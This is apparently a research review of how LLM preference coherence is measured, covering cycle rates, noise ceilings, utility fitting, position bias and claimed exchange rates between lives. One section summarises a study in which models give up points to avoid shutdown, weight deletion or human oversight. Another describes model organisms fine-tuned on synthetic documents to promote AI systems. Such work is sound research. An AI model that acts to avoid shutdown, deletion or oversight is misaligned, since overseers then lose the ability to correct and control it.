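Sharpening amplifies whatever majority pattern exists, including a circular one. Suppose a model picks option 1 over option 2, option 2 over option 3, and option 3 over option 1, each 60% of the time. If each pair is asked once, the cycle rate is 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%. If the log-odds grow tenfold, each 60% becomes 98.3% and the cycle rate rises to 95%.

At low sharpness, the cycle rates are similar, at 28% for the hidden cycle, 25% for coin tosses and 20.8% for the perfect ranking from the first table. When the log-odds are ten times larger, the rates are 95% for the hidden cycle and 0.009% for the perfect ranking. A low cycle rate in a very sharp model is therefore evidence that its preferences are ordered, but we can learn little from a high cycle rate in a model whose choices are nearly even.

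Such patterns can have ordinary causes. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical methods, describes options that differ in more than one respect, with different respects deciding different comparisons. A mixture of rankings can also produce these patterns. If a model answers each question from one of three rankings, 1-2-3, 2-3-1 or 3-1-2, chosen with equal probability, it picks 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1 two-thirds of the time each.

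*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* argues that mixtures of this kind occur in real models, based on tests in which a single noisy ranking could not account for the choices. For example, gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, was given dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If further training multiplied the log-odds of these choices, they would form a cycle more often.

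Sharpening choices can at first produce more cycles even when the majority choices form a ranking. Suppose a model picks option 1 over 2 with probability 60%, 2 over 3 with probability 60%, and 1 over 3 with probability 51%. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which only requires the last probability to be at least one half. They violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires it to be at least as large as each of the other two. The cycle rate starts at 25.8% and rises to 38.8% when the log-odds are multiplied by 10, because the model then almost always picks 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 but still picks 3 over 1 fairly often. The rate drops to 1.8% when the original log-odds are multiplied by 100. Bradley–Terry models always satisfy the strong condition, and so do Thurstonian models that give every option the same variance. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues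 fitted has a separate variance for each outcome, so it can violate the strong condition. But it still requires the last probability to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two, so it cannot represent this example.

Sharpening a circular pattern may not change the cycle rate across a whole list of options at all. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a rock-paper-scissors pattern among three equal groups of options. Each group beats one of the others and loses to the third, and choices within a group are coin tosses. On a long list, a quarter of triples are cyclic whether the winning group wins 60% of the time or always. As it wins more often, triples with one option from each group produce more cycles, which exactly offsets the drop in cycles among triples with two options from the same group. A cycle rate of 25% can therefore come from a model with no preferences or from one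 with strong circular preferences.

Whether post-training would amplify a hidden cycle depends on how it changes the log-odds. In the previous section's worked example, annotators' taste for typical text multiplied the log-odds by 6.7. The same multiplier would raise the cycle rate of the model with a 60% hidden cycle from 28% to 83%.

Giving each outcome a fixed reward works differently. It adds the difference between two outcomes' rewards to the existing log-odds of choosing one over the other, and these differences sum to zero around a loop. Suppose the rewards add 5 to the log-odds of 1 over 2, 5 to those of 2 over 3, and 10 to those of 1 over 3. The log-odds become about 5.4, 5.4 and 9.6, and the cycle rate drops to about 0.009%. Training would then replace a circular pattern with a ranking, which is a real gain in coherence. Both results are derived mathematically and were not measured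 in trained models.

### Models that had to perform the chosen task

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published experiments in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. These experiments allow a comparison of transitivity and sharpness across models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all run at a temperature of 1.0. Capability was measured by each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranged from 12 to 57.

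The study measured cycles on two sets of options. The first had 180 questions from Quora and 20 synthetic questions on subjects that models write about when given a free choice. The second had 180 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, spread across nine industry sectors. Each model faced 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of tasks, with the order of the options randomised. Only some of the possible pairs were compared, so cycles could occur on 2,400 triples of questions and 1,680 triples of tasks. The cycle count used the observed choices, apparently one per pair. Sharpness has a large effect on the cycle rate in that design because there are no repeated answers from which to take a majority.

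On the Quora questions, more capable models tended to have a lower logarithm of the cycle rate (correlation −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). They also tended to have stronger preferences on the GDPval tasks (0.55). The cycle trend weakened on both datasets when Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias, which are those that would pick one position at least 76% of the time if they had no preference between the two options.

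| Correlation of capability with log cycle rate | All 20 models | Without strongly position-biased models |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | −0.67 | −0.60 (14 models) |
| GDPval tasks | −0.41 to −0.62 | −0.25 (13 models) |

The range for GDPval covers four other measures of capability, including release date and a coding index. The remaining GDPval trend was not significant (p = 0.42). On Quora, the correlation of −0.60 was significant (p = 0.02), but the rank correlation of −0.43 was not (p = 0.13).

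A model with a strong position bias, such as one that mostly picks the first option, gives answers that follow the random order of presentation. These answers form cycles about as often as coin tosses would. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the GDPval result, but they still prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging whether a model's behaviour is consistent, but it doesn't establish that more capable models have better-ordered preferences between tasks, since they may instead produce fewer cycles because their position bias is weaker. The filtered GDPval data cannot settle this question, because a correlation of −0.25 across 13 models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.70 to +0.35.

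The rise in strength is not independent evidence either. Wang and colleagues calculated strength from the choice probabilities of a fitted Bradley–Terry model, after removing the estimated position bias. With one answer per pair, the fitted preference for an option can be strong only if that option wins consistently against different opponents. A language model with deterministic but circular choices would get a low strength score, since no list of utilities would fit its answers. Strength and transitivity would therefore tend to rise together even if the models' answers to repeated questions were equally variable at every level of capability.

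The joint rise rules out the possibility that more capable models are merely more decisive about an arbitrary set of choices, because their cycle rates would then have stayed near 25% and their fitted strength would have stayed low. It does not show whether these models have the same ranking at a larger scale or a better-ordered ranking at the same scale. Distinguishing the two would require repeated answers to the same pairs, to estimate each choice probability directly and calculate how many cycles chance alone would produce. Wang and colleagues also had no base models to test, so they could not determine which preferences came from pretraining and which from post-training.

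## Why sharper choices fit a utility model better

Utility model accuracy, like the cycle rate, improves when choices become more deterministic, even if the ranking behind them stays the same. No model can predict the random part of a choice, and that part shrinks as choices become sharper.

### The noise ceiling

Imagine a researcher who knows a model's true utilities and wants to predict one sampled answer. The best strategy is to name the option the model is more likely to pick, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Over many pairs, no predictor can beat the average of these probabilities, known as the noise ceiling:

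noise ceiling = mean of max(p, 1 − p) = ½ + ½ × mean of |2p − 1|

The ceiling is 62% for a model with log-odds of 0.5 on every pair and 92% for a model with log-odds of 2.5 on every pair. Both models follow a utility function perfectly and the researcher knows both functions exactly, so the 30-point difference comes entirely from sharpness.

The right-hand side of the formula is average confidence, which Mazeika and colleagues found rises with capability. The highest accuracy that any predictor of single answers could reach therefore rises with capability too.

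The researcher has to estimate the utilities from noisy answers, and flat choices make this harder too. Raising the log-odds from 0.5 to 2.5 makes the gap five times larger, but the standard error of the estimated log-odds grows only 1.8 times for the same number of answers. The researcher therefore needs about one-seventh as many answers from the sharper model to establish which option it prefers with the same confidence. Flat choices lower a model's score through both the data used for fitting and the data used for scoring.

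Mazeika and colleagues scored predictions against the model's majority choice, which raises the best possible accuracy. The table gives this accuracy when the label is the majority of several independent answers, with ties broken at random.

| Answers per held-out pair | Log-odds of 0.5 | Log-odds of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 92% |
| 10 | 78% | 99.98% |
| 20 | 86% | above 99.99% |

Using twenty answers per pair reduces the difference between the two models from 30 points to 14. It also explains how GPT-4o could reach an accuracy of 92.0% with an average confidence of only 90.3%. On single answers to the same pairs, its accuracy could exceed its average confidence only by luck.

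Majority labels also limit how much of a model's inaccuracy noise can explain. When each label is the majority of twenty answers, a model whose preferences follow a single ranking would score as low as 75% only if its choices split about 58% to 42% on a typical pair. If a small model scores 75% and its recorded choices are more lopsided than that, some of the shortfall must come from poor estimates of the utilities or from choices that don't fit one ranking.

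The same ceiling applies to evidence from inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. They fitted the probes to some of the model's choices and tested them on others. Probe accuracy rose with model size and approached that of the ordinary fit, which estimates each outcome's utility separately. They concluded that the models' hidden states contain representations of utility.

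The rise in probe accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion, since sharper choices would raise it even if every model represented the ranking internally equally well. The narrowing gap between the probe and the ordinary fit is stronger evidence. When a model's choices are close to 50/50, neither method can predict them much better than chance, so test noise alone would make the gap smallest in the models with the least sharp choices, but it was smallest in the large models. However, the gap could also have narrowed because noisy training answers hurt the probe more than the ordinary fit, or because larger models have more activations for a probe to use.

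### Accuracy, log-loss and squared error

Accuracy rises as choices become sharper, but sharpness can affect other scores differently. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the recorded answer, so lower is better. Even when the predicted probabilities match every p exactly, the expected log-loss equals the entropy of the choice, which falls as choices become sharper.

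Researchers can compute squared error against a single answer, coded as 0 or 1, or against the true choice probability p. With a single answer, a perfect predictor has an expected error of p(1 − p), which again favours sharp models because it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. With the true probability, a perfect predictor has zero error at any sharpness.

The second version can give a high score to a model that has no preferences. If a model chooses at random between the two outcomes in every pair, p = 0.5 throughout, and a utility function that assigns every outcome the same number predicts this exactly. The model then scores as just as coherent as one with a perfectly consistent ranking.

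The table below shows the scores for five choosers. The circular choosers prefer option 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, all with equal strength. Accuracy and log-loss use single answers, and squared error uses true probabilities. Each entry is the best value any list of utilities could achieve.

| Chooser | Accuracy | Log-loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ranked pair, log-odds 0.5 | 62% | 0.66 | 0 |
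| Ranked pair, log-odds 2.5 | 92% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Circular triple, log-odds 0.5 | 54% | 0.69 | 0.015 |
| Circular triple, log-odds 2.5 | 64% | 0.69 | 0.180 |

Sharpening the circular triple raises its accuracy from 54% to 64%, because the best rankings of the three options get two of the three circular pairs right. Its log-loss doesn't change, since the best-fitting utilities predict 50% for every pair, but its squared error increases twelvefold. A researcher who reported only accuracy would conclude that the circular model had become more coherent, and one who reported only squared error would conclude the opposite.

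True probabilities are usually unavailable, so researchers compare predictions with recorded frequencies. With k answers per pair, sampling noise adds about p(1 − p)/k to the expected squared error. At twenty answers, it adds 0.0125 for a model that chooses at random and 0.0035 for one with log-odds of 2.5. This slightly favours the sharper model, but the effect shrinks as k grows.

### Utilities without an upper limit

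Fitting a utility model usually means choosing the utilities that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded answers under the fitted model. This works well when choices are mixed. If a language model picks x over y in 12 answers out of 20, the likelihood for that pair peaks at a log-odds gap of 0.41 and falls on both sides.

If the model picks x all 20 times, the likelihood has no peak, because every increase in the utility gap improves the fit. In the logistic form, the probability of 20 identical answers is 0.38 with a gap of 3, 0.87 with a gap of 5 and 0.999 with a gap of 10, so the improvement beyond 10 is negligible. The 20 answers establish, with 95% confidence, that the gap is at least 1.8, but they put no upper limit on it.

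Comparisons with other outcomes can still limit the gap between two outcomes' utilities, as long as some of the choices conflict. A Bradley–Terry model has a finite best fit only if, for every way of dividing the outcomes into two groups, each group contains an outcome that beat one from the other group. If a language model always follows the same ranking, no lower-ranked outcome ever beats a higher-ranked one. The condition then fails wherever the ranking is split, so the best-fitting utilities are infinitely far apart.

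Software still returns finite utilities, either because it includes a regularizer or because it stops after a fixed number of steps. A regularizer penalizes large utilities, and the penalty eventually outweighs the tiny gains in likelihood from making them larger. With plain gradient descent on the logistic form, if one outcome is always chosen over another, the gap between their utilities grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so running the fit ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the gap. In either case, the researcher's settings determine how large the utilities are.

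The settings can also determine the spacing between fitted utilities. If a model always prefers $500,000 to a kayak, the kayak to $10, and $500,000 to $10, a standard regularizer places the kayak exactly halfway between the two sums, because the kayak has one win and one loss and the data are symmetrical around it. The kayak would land there even if the model valued it only slightly more than $10 or almost as much as $500,000. When there are many outcomes and every pair is compared, each outcome's fitted utility depends only on its number of wins, so the utilities are a smoothed version of the ranking.

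*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) reports a data set close to this extreme. GPT-5.1 chose between pairs drawn from 144 descriptions of how an AI might behave in teaching, such as letting a learner discover a pattern or sorting learners by cultural background. It answered each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times at a temperature of 1.0, and all ten answers agreed on about 74% of the pairs. Only 22 of 10,000 random triples formed cycles, and the fitted Thurstonian utilities matched the majority choice on 92.79% of pairs.

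Autenrieth describes no held-out set and reports accuracy over all the pairs, so the accuracy measures fit, not prediction. No utility function could have avoided some of the 742 misses, because the model's answers split five to five on 1,018 pairs, leaving no majority to predict. If the scoring assigned those ties to one side arbitrarily, they would account for around 500 of the misses. A model with fewer ties would then score higher even if its ranking were no better.

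The utilities in that study run from −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior, to +6.62, for adapting automatically to a visual impairment, while Mazeika and colleagues give a scale of −3 to 3 for their results. The wider range doesn't show that GPT-5.1 has stronger preferences than other models, because the unit of utility is a convention. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations in a Thurstonian model by the same positive number leaves its predictions unchanged. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixes every standard deviation at 1, so a utility gap of 1 implies a choice probability of 76%.

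That study also reads the probabilities of the answer tokens directly, whereas most others count sampled answers. Counting samples can put an upper limit on the estimated gaps. Twenty samples can't reliably distinguish a probability of 99.99% from one of 99%, but on the fixed scale the first implies a gap of 5.3 and the second a gap of 3.3.

### Adaptive selection of close pairs

Mazeika and colleagues chose most of their pairs adaptively. They started with a random set in which every outcome appeared in the same number of comparisons, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then looked for new pairs in the lowest percentiles for both the difference in fitted utility and the number of comparisons the two outcomes already had. If too few pairs qualified, they relaxed the limits, then filled the rest of the batch at random. They collected the new answers, refitted the utilities and repeated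 the process. They found that this was more accurate than random selection for the same number of questions.

A model is more likely to give mixed answers when two outcomes have similar utilities, and the proportions of those answers can be used to estimate the gap between them. If a model picks $500,000 over $10 every time, the size of the gap is unknown, but it can be estimated step by step through a chain of intermediate outcomes where the choices are split 60% or 70% in favor of one. Adaptive selection, which picks the closest pairs available, therefore reduces the problem of unlimited utilities in a fairly flat model. It helps much less with a sharp model, because if the model is nearly certain even about the closest pairs, the sizes of those smaller gaps are also unknown.

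The noise ceiling also depends on which pairs are used. For the simulated chooser with 30 evenly spaced options and log-odds of 0.3 between neighbours, the ceiling for single answers is 88% on all 435 pairs but 70% on the 135 pairs that are at most five places apart. If the log-odds are ten times larger, the ceilings are 99.7% and 98.9%. A researcher who scored the fit on adaptively chosen pairs would therefore find a much larger gap between flat and sharp models than one who scored it on random pairs.

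Mazeika and colleagues scored their utility model on random pairs, most of which are easier than the pairs used for fitting. This is a sensible way to describe a model's choices across the whole list, but two accuracy figures are then comparable only if the outcomes in the two lists are spread about equally widely. For example, adding an asteroid impact to a list of household objects would raise the accuracy figure.

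Their procedure has an optional last step that strengthens the fitted order. If the fitted model predicts a choice with enough confidence for a pair nobody has asked about, the researcher may add that prediction to the data as a "pseudolabel" and fit again. Pseudolabels always agree with the existing utilities, so they push outcomes further apart without adding evidence about cycles. Held-out real answers can still reveal a wrong prediction, but the size of the utilities becomes even less informative.

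### Exchange rates between outcomes

The size of utilities matters most when researchers use it to calculate how much of one thing a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues built lists of outcomes such as a number of people from a given country surviving a terminal illness. For each country X they fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers N:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers at which their curves have equal utility. If both curves have the same slope a, then:

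N_X / N_Y = exp( ( b_Y − b_X ) / a )

This method produced the claim that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* uses a similar method and restates the earlier finding as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones.

Multiplying all utilities by the same factor leaves these ratios unchanged, because the factor multiplies both a and b and cancels. The fit distorts the ratios when it shrinks some gaps between utilities more than others, which tends to happen when some choices are mixed and others are unanimous.

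For instance, a model might always choose saving 100 people over saving 10 people from the same country, and choose 10 people from country Y over 10 from country X 73% of the time. The second choice fixes b_Y − b_X at 1, but the first sets only a lower limit on the slope. If the fitted utility gap between 100 and 10 people is 10, the exchange rate is 1.3 lives from X for each life from Y. A gap of 3 gives a rate of 2.2, and a gap of 1.8 gives 3.6. All three are compatible with twenty unanimous answers. The exchange rate grows exponentially with the inverse of the slope, so a penalty that shrinks the slope can make a slight preference look like a large difference in how the model values lives.

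Other comparisons can narrow this range using only the order of the model's preferences, not the size of the utilities. If a model always prefers saving ten Americans to one Japanese person, but always prefers saving the one Japanese person to five Americans, the exchange rate lies between five and ten. Sharp choices make these bounds easier to see. An exchange rate is therefore well supported when the list contains pairs close to the point where the preference reverses, and much less so when no pair is near that point and it has to be inferred from the fitted curve.

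Mazeika and colleagues report that their curves often fit very closely, and that they dropped any entity whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05. A close fit suggests there is little noise, but it may be weak evidence of how much the model values each outcome. When choices are nearly deterministic, the fitted utilities largely reflect each outcome's position in the ranking. If the numbers on the list rise in roughly equal multiples, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the countries' outcomes interleave evenly, those positions will rise in a straight line with ln(N), however strong or weak the model's preferences are. This follows from how the fit behaves, but nobody has measured how much it contributed to the published curves.

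Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, rephrased them, inserted them into software engineering logs and relabelled the options. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. But a correlation doesn't change if one version's utilities are all doubled, and on lists that contain very good and very bad outcomes it mostly reflects the large gaps. Two sets of utilities can correlate highly and still imply different exchange rates between outcomes with similar utilities.

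Online critics of the paper raised broader objections to the inference. One argued that readers who hear that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life will expect it to give such advice in a military conflict or to weigh charities that way, but that answers to forced choices are very little evidence that it would do either. Another pointed out that the prompt presents the options as observations about the world. A model may therefore be comparing two pieces of news, and news that someone has recovered from an illness also implies that the person was ill.

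The second critic then reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with each option stating that the other group would die. Differences between nationalities and religions became much smaller. The critic concluded that the order of some outcomes might hold across wordings but the magnitudes did not.

The paper's first author replied that the team had meant the options to be read as news relative to an assumed baseline, and that comparing two groups who would otherwise die made the trade-off clear enough. He thought it fair to describe the result as valuing some lives above others, and cited the close fit of the curves. He also reported that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. He took this to show that a model's utilities depend on how much computation it can use, not that they are meaningless. This is a reasonable defence of the claim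 that some preference order exists, but it means abandoning the idea that a model has a single exchange rate, so the ten-to-one figure describes quick answers to one form of question.

### Utilities that failed to predict behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether well-fitted utilities predict anything outside the forced choices. They fitted utilities for each of seven post-trained models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, on each of four lists of outcomes, for a total of 28 fits. Three lists described saving different numbers of people or animals, by religion, species or country, and the fourth contained political policies.

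Zhou and Ackerman held out a random 5% of pairs and fitted a Thurstonian model to adaptively chosen pairs from the rest. Accuracy on the held-out pairs was high, with a mean of 0.944 and a range of 0.889 to 1.000. They concluded that a single coherent ranking describes each model's choices well. That is a fair claim about order, although *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that a mixture of several rankings can predict choices better than one.

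Zhou and Ackerman collected the choices at a temperature of 0, where a model always gives its top-scoring answer, and this helped the scores. They describe the setting as matching the protocol of *Utility Engineering*, but most experiments in that paper used a temperature of 1.0. The answers have almost no randomness at a temperature of 0, so the noise ceiling is close to 100%, and an accuracy of 0.944 can't be compared with one obtained at a higher temperature.

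The content of the lists also helped the utility model fit. On the three lists with numbers, the fitted utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved within each group (mean rank correlation 0.9998). A held-out pair that compares 1,000 people with one person is easy to predict. Mean accuracy was 0.986 for religions, where the numbers went up to 1,000, and 0.921 for policies, which have no numbers. Both of the lowest scores were for policies.

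Zhou and Ackerman then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which could not see the promised outcome, judged which entry was better in 8,400 comparisons.

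The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. On the essay task, there was also no reliable advantage when the models could reason first.

The models wrote better or worse depending on cues in the prompt. Adding a direct appeal for effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time. Entries written when winning would fund something harmful beat entries with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The judges could therefore detect changes in quality, and describing a consequence could cause such changes.

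Larger differences in utility did not reliably make the preferred side more likely to win either. The gaps between the two outcomes ranged from 0.31 to 4.23, and each additional unit multiplied the odds of the preferred side winning by 1.03 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.14). The preferred side won 49.6% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the smallest gaps and 57.3% in the tenth with the largest, but its win rate rose and fell in between.

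This part of the result is less informative than it appears. At a temperature of 0, the choices mostly show the order of a model's preferences, so a utility gap of 4 need not mean a stronger preference than a gap of 2. If the fitting procedure partly determines the sizes of the gaps, we shouldn't expect them to predict how hard a model tries. The comparison between the top and bottom thirds avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking, and it also showed no effect.

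Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings. Their experiment supports this for the quality of written work in models below the frontier, but leaves open whether the rankings matter when a model chooses what to do. Earlier work they cite found that preferences predicted some refusals and advice about donations. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. A utility function may predict similar choices without predicting effort.

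## Decisive answers that do not show a preference

Researchers who measure coherence treat each answer as a sign of which option the model ranks higher. But a model can also answer near-deterministically because it favours a particular answer letter or ignores part of the question. Such a model can look perfectly coherent or not coherent at all, depending on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

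### A habit of answering "A"

Suppose a model answers "A" to every forced choice. It has no ranking of outcomes, and its scores depend on where the researcher puts the options.

| How the researcher lists each pair | Sharpness of recorded choices | Cycle rate | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, asked once | 1 | 0% | close to 100% |
| Random order, asked once | 1 | 25% | about 50% |
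| Both orders, averaged | 0 | 0%, or 25% with random tie-breaking | no majority to predict |

The first row is easy to produce by accident. A simple program might pair each outcome on a list with every later one, always putting the earlier outcome under "A". The model's choices then reproduce the order of the list, which is transitive, so a utility model will fit them almost perfectly.

When the order of the options is random, a model with a strong position bias appears to choose at random, which is why Wang and colleagues also reported their results without such models. Averaging over both orders records every pair as a tie, which most accurately describes a model that has no preferences.

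Most real models have both preferences and a position habit, which together can produce a cycle even when the model's preferences are perfectly ranked. Suppose outcomes X, Y and Z have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the researcher always lists the worse outcome first. The model adds 1 to the utility of whichever outcome is under "A" and picks the higher total. It picks X over Y (1 against 0.6) and Y over Z (1.6 against 1.2), but Z over X (1.2 against 1). The model would give these answers every time, so repeating the questions wouldn't show that the cycle comes from the habit. Swapping the order would show this, because the model would then pick the better outcome in all three pairs.

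### Position habits as a sign of indifference

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues report that the habit of choosing an option by its position became rarer in larger models but persisted even in leading ones. They argue that models have learned to express indifference by always picking the same letter when a prompt doesn't let them decline to choose.

As evidence, they looked at pairs on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no clear favourite across both orders. Each model tended to lean towards one letter on all of these pairs, with GPT-4o often favouring "A" and Claude strongly favouring "B". They also compared utility models fitted with and without order averaging, and averaging markedly improved held-out accuracy for many language models.

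In one example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. It therefore answered "A" regardless of order only at the middle sum, where the two options are presumably close in value.

All three results would also occur if the model simply leaned towards one letter and the lean decided close calls. Let d be the model's preference for x over y in log-odds, and b its lean towards "A":

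log-odds of "A" with x listed first = b + d

log-odds of "A" with y listed first = b − d

If b is larger than the absolute value of d, the model usually answers "A" in both orders. This shows that its preference is weaker than its habit of answering "A", but it may still have a preference.

For example, suppose a model values the car at $4,000, so that its preference for a sum of money over the car is d = 10 × ln(sum / 4,000), and b is 6. The table shows how often it would answer "A" and how often it would choose the money.

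| Sum offered | "A" when money is first | "A" when car is first | Chooses money, orders averaged | Chooses money, without the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.04% | above 99.9% | 0.02% | below 0.01% |
| $3,000 | 96% | 99.99% | 48% | 5% |
| $5,000 | 99.97% | 98% | 51% | 90% |
| $10,000 | above 99.9% | 4% | 98% | 99.99% |

This model reproduces GPT-4o's pattern at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, but it prefers the car to $3,000. Without the habit, it would choose the car 95% of the time. Averaging over the two orders gives a near-tie because the habit hides this preference in both.

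The improvement in held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Suppose the letter decides half of a model's answers and a consistent ranking decides the rest. If the researcher asks each pair once in a random order, no utility model can predict more than 75% of the held-out answers, because it can predict the half decided by the letter no better than chance. Averaging over both orders turns those pairs into ties and removes the noise. The same would happen if the model were indifferent on those pairs, had weak preferences, or had failed to read the options.

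Reading the habit as indifference can also make a coherent ranking look incoherent. In the earlier example with utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, order averaging gives ties between the first and second outcomes and between the second and third, but a clear preference for the third over the first. This pattern is incoherent if the ties express indifference, because under basic decision theory a chooser who is indifferent within both tied pairs must also be indifferent between the first and third outcomes. If the ties come from a habit, the model's ranking is perfect.

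The two explanations make different predictions about log-odds. Half the sum of the two log-odds above is b, and half the difference is d. If the model generally leans towards one letter, b should be similar on all pairs. If the model uses the letter to signal indifference, b should be large only where d is close to zero. Testing this requires token probabilities, since ten identical sampled answers don't show how far the log-odds are from zero.

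Mazeika and colleagues have good reason to say that position habits don't show a lack of meaningful preferences, since GPT-4o's answers at $1,000 and $10,000 depend on the options rather than the letters. The evidence that these habits are a learned strategy is much weaker. Order averaging can also erase real preferences, most often between outcomes of similar value, and their sampling algorithm favours those pairs.

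### Answers that do not change with the cost

A model can also give a fixed answer because it always pursues the same goal, whatever the consequences. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would give up points in a game to avoid harm to themselves. Each model chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. The prompt set the goal of maximising points but attached a harmful consequence to choosing 3.

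Five versions of the game each had a different cost: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, a period of shutdown, human oversight, or a chance that the model's weights would be deleted. In the sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The prompt rated the cost or reward from 0 (none) to 10. The researchers collected 50 answers at each of the 11 levels, or 550 for each model and version.

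The level had a statistically significant effect on how often the model chose 3 in 23 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions. The researchers then graded all 48 by the size and shape of the change.

| Grade | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Adaptive (large, gradual change) | 1 |
| Threshold-based (at least a medium-sized change, gradual or abrupt) | 4 |
| Weak | 17 |
| No trade-off | 26 |

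Only the first two grades counted as meaningful preference coherence, and five cases received them. The adaptive case was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities. Three of the four threshold cases involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, switched between levels 0 and 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between levels 4 and 5.

In 14 of the 26 combinations with no trade-off, including all six for Gemini Pro 1.5, the model's behaviour did not vary at all between levels. The regression needs some variation in the answers, so it could not test for an effect in such cases. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Gemini Pro 1.5 as completely rigid and conclude that the 26 combinations show no detectable preference structure.

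That conclusion is too strong for a model that always chooses 3. Its answers fit a utility function in which one extra point outweighs even the worst penalty, but they could also come from following the instruction to maximise points, or from a habit of answering "3" without weighing anything. The game can't separate a preference for points from a preference for the digit, because the digit always equals the number of points. A version in which "1" earned three points would separate them, and varying the points would show whether the model ever switches to another option.

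A model that always chose 1 or 2 would be easier to interpret because of the control at level 0. Choosing 3 there earns the most points and carries no penalty, so a model that still avoids it is probably reacting to the mention of shutdown or deletion, not to the size of the penalty. The researchers report that the Claude models mostly stayed with option 3, so the first problem is more relevant to those models.

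Fixed answers therefore get opposite grades in the two kinds of study. In a forced-choice study, a model that always chose more points would have maximum sharpness, no cycles and perfect held-out accuracy. *Beyond Mimicry* gives the same behaviour its lowest grade. The answers alone don't justify either grade, because a strong preference and a fixed habit would both produce them.

The grading also penalises responses that are orderly but noisy. A response could reach either of the top two grades only if the model's rate of choosing its main option moved in one direction as the level rose. GPT-4o's response to restricted capabilities spanned 90 percentage points and had one of the largest effect sizes in the study, but was graded weak because the pattern was "unstable".

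A simulated chooser that followed GPT-4o's fitted curve exactly would usually fail as well, because with only 50 answers per level, sampling noise would produce at least one reversal between neighbouring levels. A model that always chooses 3 below some level and never above it would produce no reversals. All four threshold-based combinations had a range of 100 percentage points. The test is therefore easier for a near-deterministic chooser to pass, and more than five combinations may have an orderly response.

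An effect can also fail to reach statistical significance because the sample is too small. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the game after telling the models that it was the final round, to see whether they avoided outcomes such as restricted capabilities only to protect future points. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer significant, which they took as partial support for that explanation. But the regression coefficient only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and this test used 10 answers per level instead of 50. With a fifth of the data, even an unchanged response would be expected to narrowly miss significance, with a p-value of about 0.06.

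### Decisiveness after fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Some researchers report a sharpness score as a measure of coherence. The example with the most data comes from work on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to behave badly so that they can study the behaviour. Researchers often do this by fine-tuning a model on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles and company reports, that describe an AI with the behaviour.

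*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* examines how much damage this does to the rest of the model. To measure preference coherence, the researchers use the decisiveness score introduced earlier, which averages over all pairs of 500 items. They call it μ-decisiveness because they compute it from the fitted utilities μ:

μ-decisiveness = mean of |2P(x over y) − 1|, where P(x over y) = Φ( ( μ(x) − μ(y) ) / √2 )

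The researchers report the result on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained models on about 40,000 documents for each of four behaviours, including promoting AI systems and putting animal welfare ahead of the user's goals. They compared the usual method, which fine-tunes the post-trained model directly, with a method they call grafting, which trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model.

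| Model and training | Before | Direct fine-tuning | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
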